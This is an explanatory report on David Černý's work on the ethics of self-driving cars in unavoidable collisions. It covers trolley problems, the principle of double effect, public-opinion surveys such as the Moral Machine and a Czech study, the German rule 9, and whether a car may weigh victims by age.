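# David Černý on self-driving cars and unavoidable collisions

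## Who is David Černý, and what use does he see in the trolley problem?

David Černý is a Czech moral philosopher, not the sculptor of the same name. He works at two institutes of the Czech Academy of Sciences, the Institute of State and Law and the Institute of Computer Science. He studied philosophy in Bologna and Rome and took his doctorate at Charles University in Prague. In 2018 he helped to found the Karel Čapek Centre for the Study of Values in Science and Technology (CEVAST), a loose association of scholars. He has written or co-written five Czech monographs, on subjects that include abortion, animal rights and dying, according to CEVAST's *David Černý*. One of them, published in 2016, defends the principle of double effect, an old doctrine about acts that have both a good and a bad result. He followed it with an English book on the subject, *The principle of double effect* (2020).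 In April 2020 he became chairman of the Ministry of Transport's new ethics commission, as the ministry announced in *The operation of automated and autonomous vehicles* (2020). He also edited *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics: The Trolley Problem and Beyond* (Oxford University Press, 2022) with Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic and Tomáš Hříbek of the Academy's Institute of Philosophy.

Černý's work on cars focuses on unavoidable collisions involving autonomous vehicles, or self-driving cars, which are driven by software without a human driver. In an unavoidable collision, every manoeuvre open to the car will probably harm someone or something. The remaining question is one of harm distribution, meaning who should bear a harm that nobody can prevent altogether.

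Philosophers already had examples for this. In 1967 the British philosopher Philippa Foot, in an article about abortion, briefly described a tram with failed brakes. Its driver can let it run into five track workers or steer it onto another line, where it will kill one. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later replaced the driver with a passer-by at a switch, who would have no part in the five deaths if he did nothing. In another version, she put a passer-by on a footbridge beside a very fat man, whom he could push into the tram's path to stop it. In each case, killing one person would save five. Most people say they would throw the switch, but most refuse to push the man. The trolley problem is the family of puzzles that grew out of that difference.

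### A driver reacts, a car decides

In the Academy's magazine, Černý explained why he would judge a car's behaviour in a crash, even though people rarely judge a driver's last half-second. *Etika pro budoucnost* (Černoch and Matušková, 2018) begins with an elderly woman who steps into the road without noticing the car, while a small child breaks away from a parent on the far side and runs towards her. If the car only brakes, it hits both, but if it swerves to either side, it hits one. The two journalists write that a human driver would probably swerve away from whichever pedestrian he noticed first, kill the other, and reproach himself for the rest of his life although he was not to blame. They contrast this reaction with a decision made by software, which has no instinct to obey and has a real chance to choose rationally. "That is exactly why," Černý says, the car's conduct is open to ethical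 assessment.

The inference works if "decides" means that somebody chose. A car that computes a path in a fraction of a second has not deliberated in the way that would make a driver blameworthy. The people who wrote or trained its software had time to deliberate, and their choice seems fit for moral judgement. Černý does not put it this way in the magazine, but the point matters later in this report because his favourite principle depends on what agents intend.

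Jiří Wiedermann, a computer scientist at the Academy and another of the Centre's founders, objects in the same article that the whole problem is interesting but artificial, because accident statistics contain hardly any crashes of this kind. Černoch and Matušková reply that people will hold self-driving cars to much higher standards than drivers, and that cars which violate acceptable ethical principles will probably never get onto the road. Their reply concerns public acceptance and doesn't dispute the statistics. One of their own examples provides a better answer. A car is between two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without, and must move closer to one of them as the road narrows. Its choice shifts risk from one person to the other even if nobody dies, and ordinary traffic could pose that sort of choice every day. (Hříbek thinks this particular case may never come up, because he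 expects self-driving cars to run in corridors of their own.) Wiedermann himself says later in the article that the cars will have to solve ethical dilemmas in common but unpredictable situations, at junctions and crossings or while overtaking, and that the cars of 2018 did this badly. His objection therefore applies to the staged choice between two deaths, but not to the question of how a car should spread risk.

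### The principle of double effect

Černý's own tool for the tram cases is the principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. Černý (2015), in *Princip dvojího účinku*, the dissertation whose chapter plan his 2016 book largely keeps, gives it four conditions. A person may do something with a good and a bad effect if:

1. the act itself, apart from its consequences, is good or at least morally indifferent;
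2. the agent intends only the good effect, though he may foresee and tolerate the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not a means to the good one;
4. the good effect outweighs the bad one.

| Condition | Switch | Footbridge | Car that swerves from two pedestrians into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nature of the act | Met: moving a switch is indifferent | Not met: pushing the man is killing an innocent person | Met: steering is indifferent |
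| 2. Intention | Met: the passer-by wants the five to live | Not met: he wants the man to hit the tram | Met, if someone's aim of sparing the two counts as the car's |
| 3. Means | Met: if the one worker jumped clear, the five would still live | Not met: only the man's body stops the tram | Met: if the lone pedestrian jumped clear, the two would still live |
| 4. Balance | Met: five against one | Met: five against one | Met, by a smaller margin |

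The switch and footbridge columns follow Černý and the magazine. The car column extends their reasoning, since Černoch and Matušková report only that people will agree on the swerve, even though it steers the car at someone who was not in its way.

The car passes the test of double effect, but that is weak support for using the principle in cars, because rival theories give the same verdict. A utilitarian looks only at consequences, and two deaths are worse than one. Foot held that duties not to harm outrank duties to help, and that numbers matter when duties of the same kind conflict. The driver of her tram will kill somebody whichever way he steers, so he should kill fewer people, and a moving car is in the same position. Foot's view and double effect give different verdicts on Thomson's passer-by, who lets five people die if he does nothing and kills one if he acts. On Foot's ranking,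 he must not touch the switch. Most people think he may, and Černý counts this as an advantage for double effect. That advantage matters less for self-driving cars, because the car is itself the runaway vehicle and seldom a bystander.

### Whose intention, and the loop

Conditions two and three both depend on intention, which Černý defines as a state that guides what a person does and what he would do next. To test for it, Černý (2019), in *Princip dvojího účinku a trolleyologie*, imagines a tram driver who has long wanted to murder a certain man, sees him alone on the side track, and turns the tram onto him without hesitation. The five workers on the main line survive, just as they do when a decent driver turns the tram. The drivers' intentions show in how they would react if the man noticed the tram in time and jumped out of the way. The decent driver would be relieved, while the murderous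 one would start planning another way to kill him, perhaps with poison.

In the dissertation, Černý defines something as a means to a goal if and only if the agent intends it as one. Under this definition, a man who pushes someone off the bridge only because he wants to kill, and stops the tram without realising it, has not used his victim as a means to saving five people. This matters for software because, if nobody intends anything when a car swerves, the second and third conditions have nothing to apply to.

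The two obvious candidates for the missing agent are the programmer and the software. The programmer certainly has intentions, but acts long before the crash and towards nobody in particular. The principle can still apply if we assess the adoption of a rule, whose good and bad effects are spread over many journeys. The software can be the agent if we treat an intention as a role in planning rather than a feeling. Černý's own test suits this approach, because the test is whether the car changes course to follow the lone pedestrian when he leaps aside. A car that was only avoiding the other two would not follow him.

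Černý makes neither proposal. His 2019 article discusses only human agents, including surgeons, dentists, tram drivers and mountaineers, and he doesn't settle whose intention counts in a self-driving car in any known text. He does distinguish the intention that explains *what* someone is doing from the intention that explains *why*, which might help. A human driver has both intentions. In a self-driving car, the software determines what the car does at the time, but its makers decided why well beforehand. This is a reason to look to the makers' intentions, as is the fact that only the makers can be held responsible.

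The other, older difficulty concerns the third condition directly. In Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main one, so a tram sent along it would come back and kill the five if the one worker there were not heavy enough to stop it. The five therefore survive only because the tram hits him. Thomson thinks one may still throw the switch, since the shape of the track can hardly change the morality of the act. If she is right, it seems permissible to use a man's death as a means, and the third condition is false. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci agrees that this would follow, but doubts that people share Thomson's verdict. In the survey results he relies on, about 77 per cent would throw the switch in the ordinary case, but only roughly half would in the loop case.

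Černý replies that a necessary condition is not always a means. The passer-by saves the five by throwing the switch. The rescue can succeed only if the heavy man dies, but the passer-by does not throw the switch in order to kill him. Černý then applies his test. If the heavy man sees the tram and jumps off the track, the passer-by will not try to shove him back and will have to accept that the rescue has failed.

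This reply is open to doubt. Černý grants that the passer-by would leave the switch alone if the heavy man were thin or absent, so the passer-by is counting on the collision. His unwillingness to shove the man back may show that he is decent, but not that the collision was never part of his plan. The man on the footbridge could also use the same defence and say that he saves the five by pushing, and that the death is merely necessary. Černý can answer him with the *what* intention, since throwing a person in front of a tram is a different act from moving a switch. But then the first condition decides the verdict, and the third adds little.

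This is probably a small problem for cars. The philosophers Basl and Behrends (2020), in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest a road version of the footbridge case. An empty car is out of control and heading for five pedestrians, and a second self-driving car, with one passenger, could stop it by driving into it. The weight of the second car stops the first, and would do so even if nobody were inside, so by Černý's test the passenger's death is not a means of saving the pedestrians. Human bodies seldom stop cars, so it is hard to construct a realistic case in which a manoeuvre works only because the victim is there.

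### Trolley Pessimism and the uses that remain

All of this assumes that tram cases can teach us something about traffic, which many writers on the subject no longer believed by 2022. In its call for contributions to the future Oxford volume, the Institute of State and Law (2018) described the literature as still dominated by the trolley problem and gave the first part the working title "Algorithms beyond the Trolley Problems". The finished book has twenty-six chapters in four parts. Only the first part is about trolley problems; the others cover wider ethical issues, political philosophy and the city. Černý wrote the introduction to the first part and a chapter on age and discrimination. Wane (2025) reviewed the volume in the journal *Prometheus*.

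In that introduction, *Autonomous Vehicles and Trolley Problems* (2022), Černý reconstructs the earlier work's assumption that, because tram cases and car crashes seem to share a structure, one should be able to reason by analogy from the simple case to the real one. If saving the most lives makes a choice right in a tram case, the same procedure should work in everyday traffic. He then reports a growing consensus against this assumption. Some scholars still defend the cases, but many, "maybe the majority", hold some form of what he calls Trolley Pessimism. The grounds he gives for it are either that tram cases and real road situations have no relevant similarities, or that the technological obstacles are so great that it is doubtful whether anyone can program a car to follow a set of ethical rules.

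Basl and Behrends had already used the label in 2020, opposite "Trolley Optimism", the view that one should settle the right answer in a tram case and program cars to match. They think the first ground is weak. Critics had pointed out that tram cases leave out legal liability and treat every outcome as certain, but Basl and Behrends answer that one can add liability to a thought experiment, or give the switch an 80 per cent chance of working. This seems right, and it means the missing similarities are often a fault of the particular example and not of the method. Basl and Behrends take more seriously a milder form of Černý's technical ground, which is that developers train much of a car's behaviour instead of writing it out rule by rule, so a choice about one kind of crash affects how the car drives everywhere else. They still think a tram case can help to test a general principle, such as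 saving as many lives as possible, which designers then apply to the car's driving as a whole.

In his introduction, Černý describes the pessimists without making clear whether he agrees with them. The same autumn, he told the Academy's press office that the trolley problem was valuable, and Akademie věd ČR's *Autonomní vozidla* (2022) quotes his reasons. The problem lets researchers study people's moral intuitions about how to distribute harm, meaning their immediate judgements about cases. He says people need to know what they expect of machines in a crisis. The problem also helps to analyse situations where harm must be distributed, such as when every manoeuvre means hitting another vehicle, a pedestrian or an animal. (In the Academy's English translation, harm distribution instead helps to analyse trolley dilemmas.) Finally, it helps to map the situations in which technology with some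 autonomy damages property, health or lives.

None of these uses requires the analogy that the pessimists attack. One can use a tram case to work out who might be harmed and how, without programming its answer into a car. The mapping is perhaps the most optimistic of the three uses, because a case with two options and known outcomes is a poor guide to a road where the car may not know how many people are in front of it. According to the Czech Academy of Sciences' *Autonomous vehicles* (2022), contributors to the Oxford volume make the same complaint about the model.

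*Of Trolleys and Self-Driving Cars* finds it more plausible that people's differing intuitions about the tram cases do not respond to any morally relevant difference. If so, a manufacturer may still learn from them what the public expects, which is the only use Černý claims for them in the press release. They would be less useful in his defence of double effect. He says there that intuitions are a solid starting point for argument, though not proof of the principle, but they are not a solid starting point if they don't respond to anything morally relevant.

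People also don't always act on the verdicts they give. Černoch and Matušková describe a 2017 episode of the documentary series *Mind Field*, in which the presenter Michael Stevens led seven people to believe that they were watching a real train approach real workers and could divert it. Around 90 per cent of people say in questionnaires that they would throw the switch, but only two of the seven did. As the journalists note, seven people are far too few to establish a rate. A programmer who wants a car to match human judgement would still have to decide whether to follow what people say they would do or what they do.

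## How far should surveys such as the Moral Machine guide the programming?

The Moral Machine is the largest attempt to find out what people expect of a self-driving car in an unavoidable collision. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put it online in 2016. Each visitor judges thirteen cases that resemble the trolley problem, in which a car cannot stop in time and will kill someone whichever way it goes. The visitor has to choose between two certain outcomes, such as killing a child by staying on course or killing two women by swerving. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the nine factors that vary from case to case: species (people or pets), number, age, sex, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians are crossing legally, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve.

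In 2018 Edmond Awad and colleagues published an analysis of almost 40 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. For each factor, they calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than its opposite. The strongest preferences were for people over pets (0.58), more lives over fewer (0.51) and the young over the old (0.49). Since every decision spares one side, a score of 0.49 means people spared the younger characters roughly three times in four. The preferences for the law-abiding and for people of high social status each scored 0.35. The preferences for fit people (0.16), women (0.12), pedestrians over passengers (0.1) and staying on course (0.06) were weak.

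Awad and colleagues also sorted countries into three clusters: Western (North America and many European countries), Eastern (many Far Eastern countries) and Southern (Latin America and countries with French influence). People in the Eastern cluster gave much less weight to youth. People in countries with greater economic inequality more strongly preferred to spare those of high status. Awad and colleagues concluded that policymakers should be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of such differences.

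The result for social status shows why programmers cannot simply copy these preferences into a car. People favoured sparing those with high status as strongly as those who obeyed the law, so a programmer who wants to use one preference and ignore the other needs a reason from outside the survey. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on the experiment, has explained that the team included status to show the limits of using such experiments for public policy, according to *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review article on a book by Paulo and Kirchmair.

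A common objection is that the sample was huge but not representative. In the Academy's magazine, Černoch and Matušková attribute this objection to unnamed critics and call it justified, because people could answer more than once and nothing ensured that all social groups took part. This is the journalists' own view. They quote Černý in the article, but not on the Moral Machine. Hölzer adds that too few people took part in African countries for an African cluster to emerge. More answers from the same kinds of visitor would not make the sample representative, so the experiment is a poor guide to what, say, the Czech public wants.

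Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also suspected a fault in the questions, and Paulo and colleagues describe how the pair tested for it. When Bigman and Gray offered two answers, 96.1 per cent of respondents preferred a car that saves children to one that saves the elderly. When they added a third answer, treating both equally, 22.2 per cent chose the children and 77.3 per cent chose equality. The new answer was the only one that did not mention killing, which may have made it attractive. In a second study with better wording, 38.8 per cent chose the young and 61.1 per cent chose equality.

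Awad and colleagues replied with data from 585,531 visitors who could correct their results by moving sliders, including to a neutral middle position. Nearly all moved at least one slider, but the strong preferences remained, including the one for the young. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people don't like to contradict choices they have just made. They also point out that equal treatment could mean ignoring who the people are or choosing at random, and respondents may have had either in mind. When a question offers only two answers, we can't tell whether someone who picks the child thinks the car should favour a child or thinks it should favour nobody but had to choose.

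### Which car would Czechs choose?

Černý co-wrote *How virtue signalling makes us better* (Kopecký, Jirout Košová and colleagues, 2022), which reports a smaller survey of 2,769 volunteers. The survey avoids some of this trouble because it leaves out age, sex and other personal characteristics and asks what kind of car people want. Robin Kopecký, a researcher at Charles University's Faculty of Science, developed the idea, analysed the data under Jaroslav Flegr's supervision, and drafted the paper with Černý and Daniel Novotný.

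The volunteers filled in the questionnaire online between May and December 2017. They first read that, according to experts, self-driving cars could prevent 95 per cent of fatal accidents, and then worked through nine pictures of collisions. At the end they chose between three cars:

- The selfish car, which the questionnaire called the "Tank", protects its passengers over any number of bystanders.
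- The altruistic car, or "Calculator", minimises the number of deaths, even if its passengers die.
- The conservative car, or "Knight", does not change direction if that would kill someone, even if it would save more people.

Respondents made this choice five times. They chose a car for themselves, first assuming that nobody could find out its type and then assuming that anyone could see it at first glance. They chose one in secret for their "beloved child". They also imagined voting in parliament, secretly and then publicly, on which type should become the only legal one.

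| Choice | Selfish | Altruistic | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own car, secret | 45.2% | 45.2% | 9.6% |
| Own car, visible to others | 30.0% | 58.1% | 11.8% |
| Child's car, secret | 66.6% | 27.9% | 5.6% |
| Vote in parliament, secret | 20.6% | 66.9% | 12.5% |
| Vote in parliament, public | 17.1% | 69.9% | 13.0% |

When others could see the choice, the share who wanted a selfish car for themselves fell by a third. Of about 1,215 people who chose the selfish car in secret, 438 gave it up once the choice was visible, while only 32 people switched to it. Publicity affected the vote less, where few people had favoured the selfish car to begin with.

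Kopecký and colleagues name the main limits of their sample. The volunteers selected themselves, mostly through a website and Facebook page for people who like to take part in research. Almost two-thirds were women, half were between 25 and 32, and more than a third had a master's degree or a doctorate. They had to finish a questionnaire of about 90 minutes that included questions about the beauty of plants. The researchers do not present the volunteers as representative of Czechs, and they stress that the answers are self-reports, not records of purchases.

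Another weakness in the design matters more for the finding about publicity. All five questions were on one page, so respondents could see that the researchers were comparing secret choices with public ones. Nobody watched the respondents choose, so the result shows how people think an audience would affect them, which may differ from its actual effect.

The authors also contrast their respondents with the German ethics commission, whose 2017 rules forbid offsetting victims against one another. They take this to mean the conservative car, the least popular type in all five rows, and suggest that attitudes may differ between cultures. But they are comparing German experts with Czech volunteers, and the difference could be between experts and the public in any country. They also report that under the German rules, reducing the number of injuries may be justifiable, which is hard to reconcile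 with a car that never intervenes.

### Approving of a car and buying it

The table shows a version of a conflict that Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan described in 2016. Their American respondents wanted other people to have cars that save the most lives, but for themselves they preferred a car that protects its passengers. As Kopecký (2019) points out in *Morální problémy autonomních vozidel*, they also didn't want the state to make the life-saving cars compulsory. Each buyer is safer in a tank whatever the others drive, but more people die if everyone has one. Kopecký, writing alone, fears an arms race in which buyers want ever bigger tanks once selfish cars become normal.

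The Czech figures differ from the American ones in two ways. First, Czech respondents choosing secretly for themselves split evenly between the selfish and altruistic cars, and only the choice for a child produced a selfish majority. Černoch and Matušková therefore overstate the case when they write that people want a selfish car for themselves. Second, two-thirds of the Czechs voted to make the altruistic car the only legal type, whereas the Americans rejected compulsion. The two results are compatible, because the Czechs were asked only which type should become compulsory and could not vote to leave the choice to buyers.

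In 2018 Černoch and Matušková reported a proposal from Černý and his colleagues to require a clear mark on selfish cars, or "tanks". The group expected that far fewer people would then be willing to buy one, because they would be ashamed to let the neighbours see that their car was less ethical. The journalists present this as a partial solution and attribute it to the group rather than quoting Černý. In the 2022 paper, which develops the idea, Kopecký and colleagues would prefer the state to decide which type of car is permissible. If buyers are free to choose, they want the law to require a visible sign such as a colour or stripe. They reject higher taxes on selfish cars because these would let the rich buy protection at other people's expense. They also want the law and the technology to make false signs as difficult as possible, so that owners can't enjoy the reputation of an altruistic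 car while running selfish software.

The survey gives this idea some support, but 30 per cent still chose the selfish car when everyone could see it. The researchers asked about a child's car, where the conflict is sharpest, only as a secret choice, so nobody knows whether the 66.6 per cent would fall if a stripe made the choice public. Parents may well feel no shame about protecting a child, and other parents may not blame them. The authors admit they are less sure what to do about this preference and suggest telling parents how safe school buses and driverless taxis are.

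Shame may also work less well on the road than in a questionnaire. Kopecký observes that tanks already exist, since heavy cars with high seats protect the people inside them better than small cars do. People buy SUVs even though everyone can see them. A label might deter buyers somewhat better, because an SUV's owner can claim to have wanted the boot space, while the owner of a marked tank would have no such excuse. But the shame depends on most people disapproving, and it would fade if tanks became as common as Kopecký fears. He also expects many people to share cars instead of owning them, and others could then infer little about the person inside from a stripe on the car.

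The mark on an altruistic car would also send a mixed message. Neighbours may admire that the car will sacrifice its owner to save several strangers, but not that it will swerve into one pedestrian to save two. Kopecký and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who knew that others were watching became *less* willing to sacrifice one person for several. They say their own results differ because their respondents would be risking their own lives. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because their questions do not separate the two kinds of sacrifice.

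The authors prefer to let the state decide, but Kopecký had pointed out a drawback of this three years earlier. If the state insisted strictly on calculators, people might keep their old cars and go on driving themselves. He therefore suggested a mixture of calculator and tank, and argued that self-driving cars with any of the three programs would save thousands of lives by removing drivers' errors. The survey does not show how likely people are to keep driving themselves, because it did not offer respondents that choice.

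Depending on the question, between 17 and 67 per cent of the same people favoured the selfish car. Anyone who wants to program cars according to public opinion must first decide which of these answers counts. Kopecký and colleagues lean towards the public and general ones. They believe that the most common ethical theories support the altruistic car, especially consequentialism (the view that only outcomes matter). They think that if people favour the selfish car when choosing in secret, this is a sign that they do not endorse it on reflection. They may be right, but people can also conform to a view they don't hold when others are watching. The argument for the altruistic car has to come from ethics, and the survey can at most show that many people would accept the conclusion.

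### Intuitions as data

The Czech ethics commission, which Černý chairs, addressed this problem in *Etická doporučení pro provoz propojených a autonomních vozidel* (2021). The text is collective, so not every sentence necessarily expresses his own view. In the 2022 press release, he is quoted making only the more modest claim that people need to know what they expect of machines in a crisis.

The commission gives practical reasons for studying people's intuitions. Public support for the technology and trust in it depend on these intuitions, which can also make laws easier or impossible to pass. Manufacturers will not build cars that customers refuse to buy. But a solution based on intuitions alone may be misleading and do considerable damage. Agreement among respondents cannot be the last step, because intuitions are "mere data". People who have never used a self-driving car may think differently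 once they have, and a law is much harder to change than an opinion.

The commission therefore recommends monitoring intuitions regularly, at public expense, and asking about particular problems instead of whether people would like self-driving cars in general. It is not quite consistent about how often to do this, since it calls for a survey of public mood and moral intuitions at least once a year but then says that researchers should repeat the existing Czech study at least every three years.

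It dates that study to 2019 and attributes it to the Institute of State and Law and Charles University's Faculty of Science. This may be the survey of 2,769 people, although those answers date from 2017. The authors' affiliations include both institutions, the Academy's magazine mentioned their joint research on intuitions in 2018, and the commission describes the 2019 study as the first of its kind. But there may have been a second survey, because Technický týdeník, a Czech technical newspaper, reported on a state-funded project in which both institutions promised a new online questionnaire about moral intuitions and buying preferences. Since the documents do not settle the matter, it would be a mistake to count the 2019 study as independent confirmation of the published one. If they are the same, the commission's claim that the intuitions of "the Czech population" resemble those of other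 countries rests on volunteers who do not represent that population.

The commission proposes two corrections to raw intuitions, both from the American philosopher John Rawls. The first is the veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. In the commission's version, respondents should disregard any advantage they would personally gain from a choice. Suppose a car can kill either its one passenger or five pedestrians, and a respondent is equally likely to be any of the six. The respondent then has a five in six chance of dying if the car is selfish, and a one in six chance if it is altruistic. Somebody who knows that he is the passenger is certain to survive in the selfish car and certain to die in the altruistic one.

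The veil therefore removes the bias that led people to secretly favour the selfish car. A theory is still needed, because the calculation assumes an equal chance of being in each position and Rawls did not. He thought that people behind the veil should make the worst possible position as good as it can be, and here the worst position is death whichever car they choose. The veil also doesn't help when people buy a car, because they know who will sit in it.

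The second correction is reflective equilibrium, the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they fit. They may revise a principle such as harm minimisation if it has intolerable implications in some case, or give up an intuition if it conflicts with a principle that works well everywhere else. The commission hopes that this will lead to what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same rules, each for their own reasons. This is a sensible way to use surveys, since it gives intuitions some weight but allows people to reject them on the basis of argument. The commission does not say who should do the adjusting or how anyone would know when it was finished. Elsewhere it recommends the method for finding solutions to collision dilemmas that are socially acceptable and economically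 advantageous for the parties involved. That is a different aim, because a rule could satisfy the public and the car industry and still be unjust.

The ministry (Ministerstvo dopravy) has since put a question of this kind to the public in its *Dotazník ke zprávě Etické komise*, a questionnaire about the commission's report. A car will hit two pedestrians if it turns left and one if it turns right. Respondents can say that it should always choose the least harm, that it should turn right only if this does not endanger its passengers, or that it should not try to change "fate". According to an accompanying comment, most authors favour minimising harm, though this will sometimes mean sacrificing the passengers. Respondents who read the comment before answering therefore learn which answer the experts prefer. The commission had recommended that respondents set aside their own interests, but the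 question itself does not instruct them to do so.

### A stronger case for public opinion

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair give public preferences a larger role in their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025). They agree with the commission that majority opinion does not make a rule right. The commission values intuitions mostly because the technology needs public trust, but Paulo and Kirchmair think intuitions should also help justify the rules. According to Hölzer, they follow the political philosopher David Miller, who holds that a theory of justice should guide action and must therefore be accessible to the people it is meant to guide. Decisions about who bears the risks of traffic call for broad public debate, in which philosophers help by formulating principles, working out their implications and criticising them.

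Their method is again a form of reflective equilibrium, which Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane designed for public policy. It combines ethical theories that have survived decades of criticism with "laundered" preferences, from which researchers have removed the effects of bias and bad survey design. An equality option is one way to launder them. The method is more definite than the commission's proposal because it specifies which theories and preferences may be used. It also gives the researchers who do the laundering a lot of power. They need a moral theory to classify a preference for people of high status as a bias, and if they classify it that way, it disappears from the final rules.

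Paulo and Kirchmair think that one preference survives, most people's wish for the car to protect the larger group. They say that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6 per cent still preferred to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer checked the supplementary data and believes that the two figures are the wrong way round. If he is right, the book loses a central piece of evidence. But the other results give some reason to doubt this. In the first study, whose wording made equality more attractive, only 39.7 per cent chose it over saving more lives. It would be odd if that share had doubled under the second study's fairer wording, when the share choosing equality between young and old fell.

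The Czech survey cannot settle the question because it offered no equality option. The closest option was the conservative car, which treats people alike only by leaving them to their fate, and at most 13 per cent chose it.

Hölzer would also exclude preferences that no car can act on. Current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age, sex or social status, and they sometimes fail even to count the people in front of them. On this view, most of what the Moral Machine measured is irrelevant to programming today's cars.

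## May a car take age into account when it cannot save everyone?

Suppose, though, that a car could tell a child from an elderly woman and, as in the example from the Academy's magazine, could spare only one of them. Černoch and Matušková expect most people to spare the child, who probably has more good life ahead and would lose more by dying. Visitors to the Moral Machine also strongly preferred to spare the young. In 2018 Černý was not ready to turn this preference into a rule. He told the two journalists that cars would then systematically discriminate by age. There was one moral argument for sacrificing the grandmother and another against it, and even ethicists did not yet know how to resolve the conflict.

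By October 2022 he had changed his mind about the charge of discrimination. He told the Czech Academy of Sciences that differentiating by age does not have to be discrimination under "certain clearly defined conditions". He did not explain the change there, but the pandemic had begun in the meantime. Newspapers reported that doctors in Italy and Spain were refusing ventilators to patients over 70 or 80, and Černý wrote two texts in Czech about age and the allocation of scarce treatment. They set out much of the reasoning that he later applied to cars.

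### The German ban

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had already rejected any distinction of this kind. Its fourteen members, under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published twenty rules for automated driving. Rule 9 covers unavoidable accidents and has four parts:

- Software must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
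- It must not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who do not.

The ban on offsetting seems to conflict with the permission to reduce injuries. The commission explains that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who will be in the crash. A program that minimises the number of victims is then in everyone's interest, even that of the people it will one day kill, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

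It refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It follows a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because this would reduce the people sacrificed to mere instruments. But the members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. The magazine's example is such a case, because the car will hit both the child and the woman unless it swerves.

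The ban on personal features became law in July 2021. The German act on autonomous driving, which covers vehicles that drive themselves within approved areas, requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, point out that legislators left the term "personal characteristics" undefined. They doubt whether crossing the road illegally would count as one, but they list age among the ordinary examples. They also find no clear statement on whether a car may consider how many people it would hit. One of these critics, Christoph Lütge, had been a member of the commission.

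Miroslav Vacura, a philosopher at the Prague University of Economics and Business, criticises the German rules in *Etické otázky provozu autonomních vozidel ve středoevropském kontextu*, but he mentions the ban on distinguishing by age only in passing and does not attack it. His main complaints are that the rules would keep out cars that are only as safe as human drivers, even if those cars gave disabled people mobility, and that the commission relies on Kantian ethics without saying so. The second complaint matters for age because Kant's idea that each person is an end in himself strongly supports rule 9, while somebody who judges actions by their results will want to know why a car should ignore the difference between losing eight years of life and losing seventy.

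Černý gives such a person an argument. It contrasts with Germany's rule 9, which he does not mention in his chapter's abstract or his statement to the press. He must have known the German rules, because a 2022 paper he co-wrote on Czech car preferences discusses them.

### Why Černý thinks it is not direct discrimination

According to the abstract of Černý's chapter in the Oxford volume, *Autonomous Vehicles, the Badness of Death, and Discrimination* (2022), he first examines typical cases of direct discrimination and draws a "semiformal" definition from them. He then defends the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a person because it takes away the good life they would otherwise have had. Finally, he applies both to a car that has two possible trajectories, each of which would kill one person, and concludes that choosing between the two people by age would not be direct discrimination.

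The abstract does not include the definition. Černý had published one two years earlier, in a chapter on ventilators that begins with the same two steps. It appeared in *Vítězové a poražení* (2020), a book by five researchers at the Institute of State and Law. He may have revised it for cars, but in the 2020 version an agent directly discriminates against people with some property P if:

1. the agent treats them differently from people without P;
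2. they are worse off as a result, because they lose some good and the others do not;
3. the agent treats them differently because they have P;
4. P has no relevant connection with the treatment.

Černý thinks that other definitions sometimes leave out the fourth condition. An employer who dismisses a man for being a bad worker meets the first three, yet nobody would call this discrimination, because bad work is a good reason for dismissal. Skin colour is not a good reason, whatever the employer feels about it. Černý admits that he cannot say in general what makes a connection relevant.

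The second step conflicts with Epicurus's argument that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes. Černý (2021), in *Věk a spravedlivá alokace zdrojů*, an article in a journal for neurologists, replies with the example of a lost cheque. A rich uncle you have never heard of posts you a cheque for several million crowns. It gets lost, the uncle dies, and you never find out. You don't feel the loss, but it was still bad for you, because your life would have been better if the cheque had arrived. Černý probably uses the same example in the Oxford chapter, which has a section headed "Check".

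The 2020 chapter turns this comparison into a formula. The value of an event *e* for a person *S* is

V(S, e) = IV(S, W) − IV(S, W*)

where W is the actual world, in which the event happens, and W* is the most similar world in which it does not. IV adds up everything that is good or bad in itself for the person in that world, with the bad things counted as negative. If V is below zero, the event is bad for the person. An early death usually takes away more good life than a late one, so it has a lower value.

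In the 2021 article Černý applies this to two patients, aged 20 and 70, who have the same chance of surviving if they get the only ventilator. We do not know how long either would live, but we can reasonably assume that the younger patient would lose much more by dying, so he should get it. Černý rejects drawing lots, which some followers of Rawls have proposed, because a lottery ignores this difference. He also denies that the doctor is discriminating, because the doctor uses age only as an indicator of how bad each death would be, not as the criterion itself.

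This last reply isn't enough by itself. An employer who rejects women of thirty because they are more likely to take parental leave is also using sex and age only as indicators, and this is a standard example of direct discrimination. Černý has to rely on his fourth condition and show that age is relevant to the choice in the way that bad work is relevant to dismissal. Age is relevant only if the smaller loss is a good reason to let one person die instead of another. The deprivation account doesn't establish this, because it is a theory of what makes death bad for the person who dies.

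### From a worse death to a rule for cars

Suppose a child of 8 has about 70 years ahead of her and a woman of 80 has about 8. If each good year counts as one unit, the child's life is worth 8 units if she dies now and 78 if she doesn't, so V is 8 − 78, or −70. For the woman, V is 80 − 88, or −8. The years each has already lived cancel out. On the deprivation account, death is therefore almost nine times as bad for the child as for the woman.

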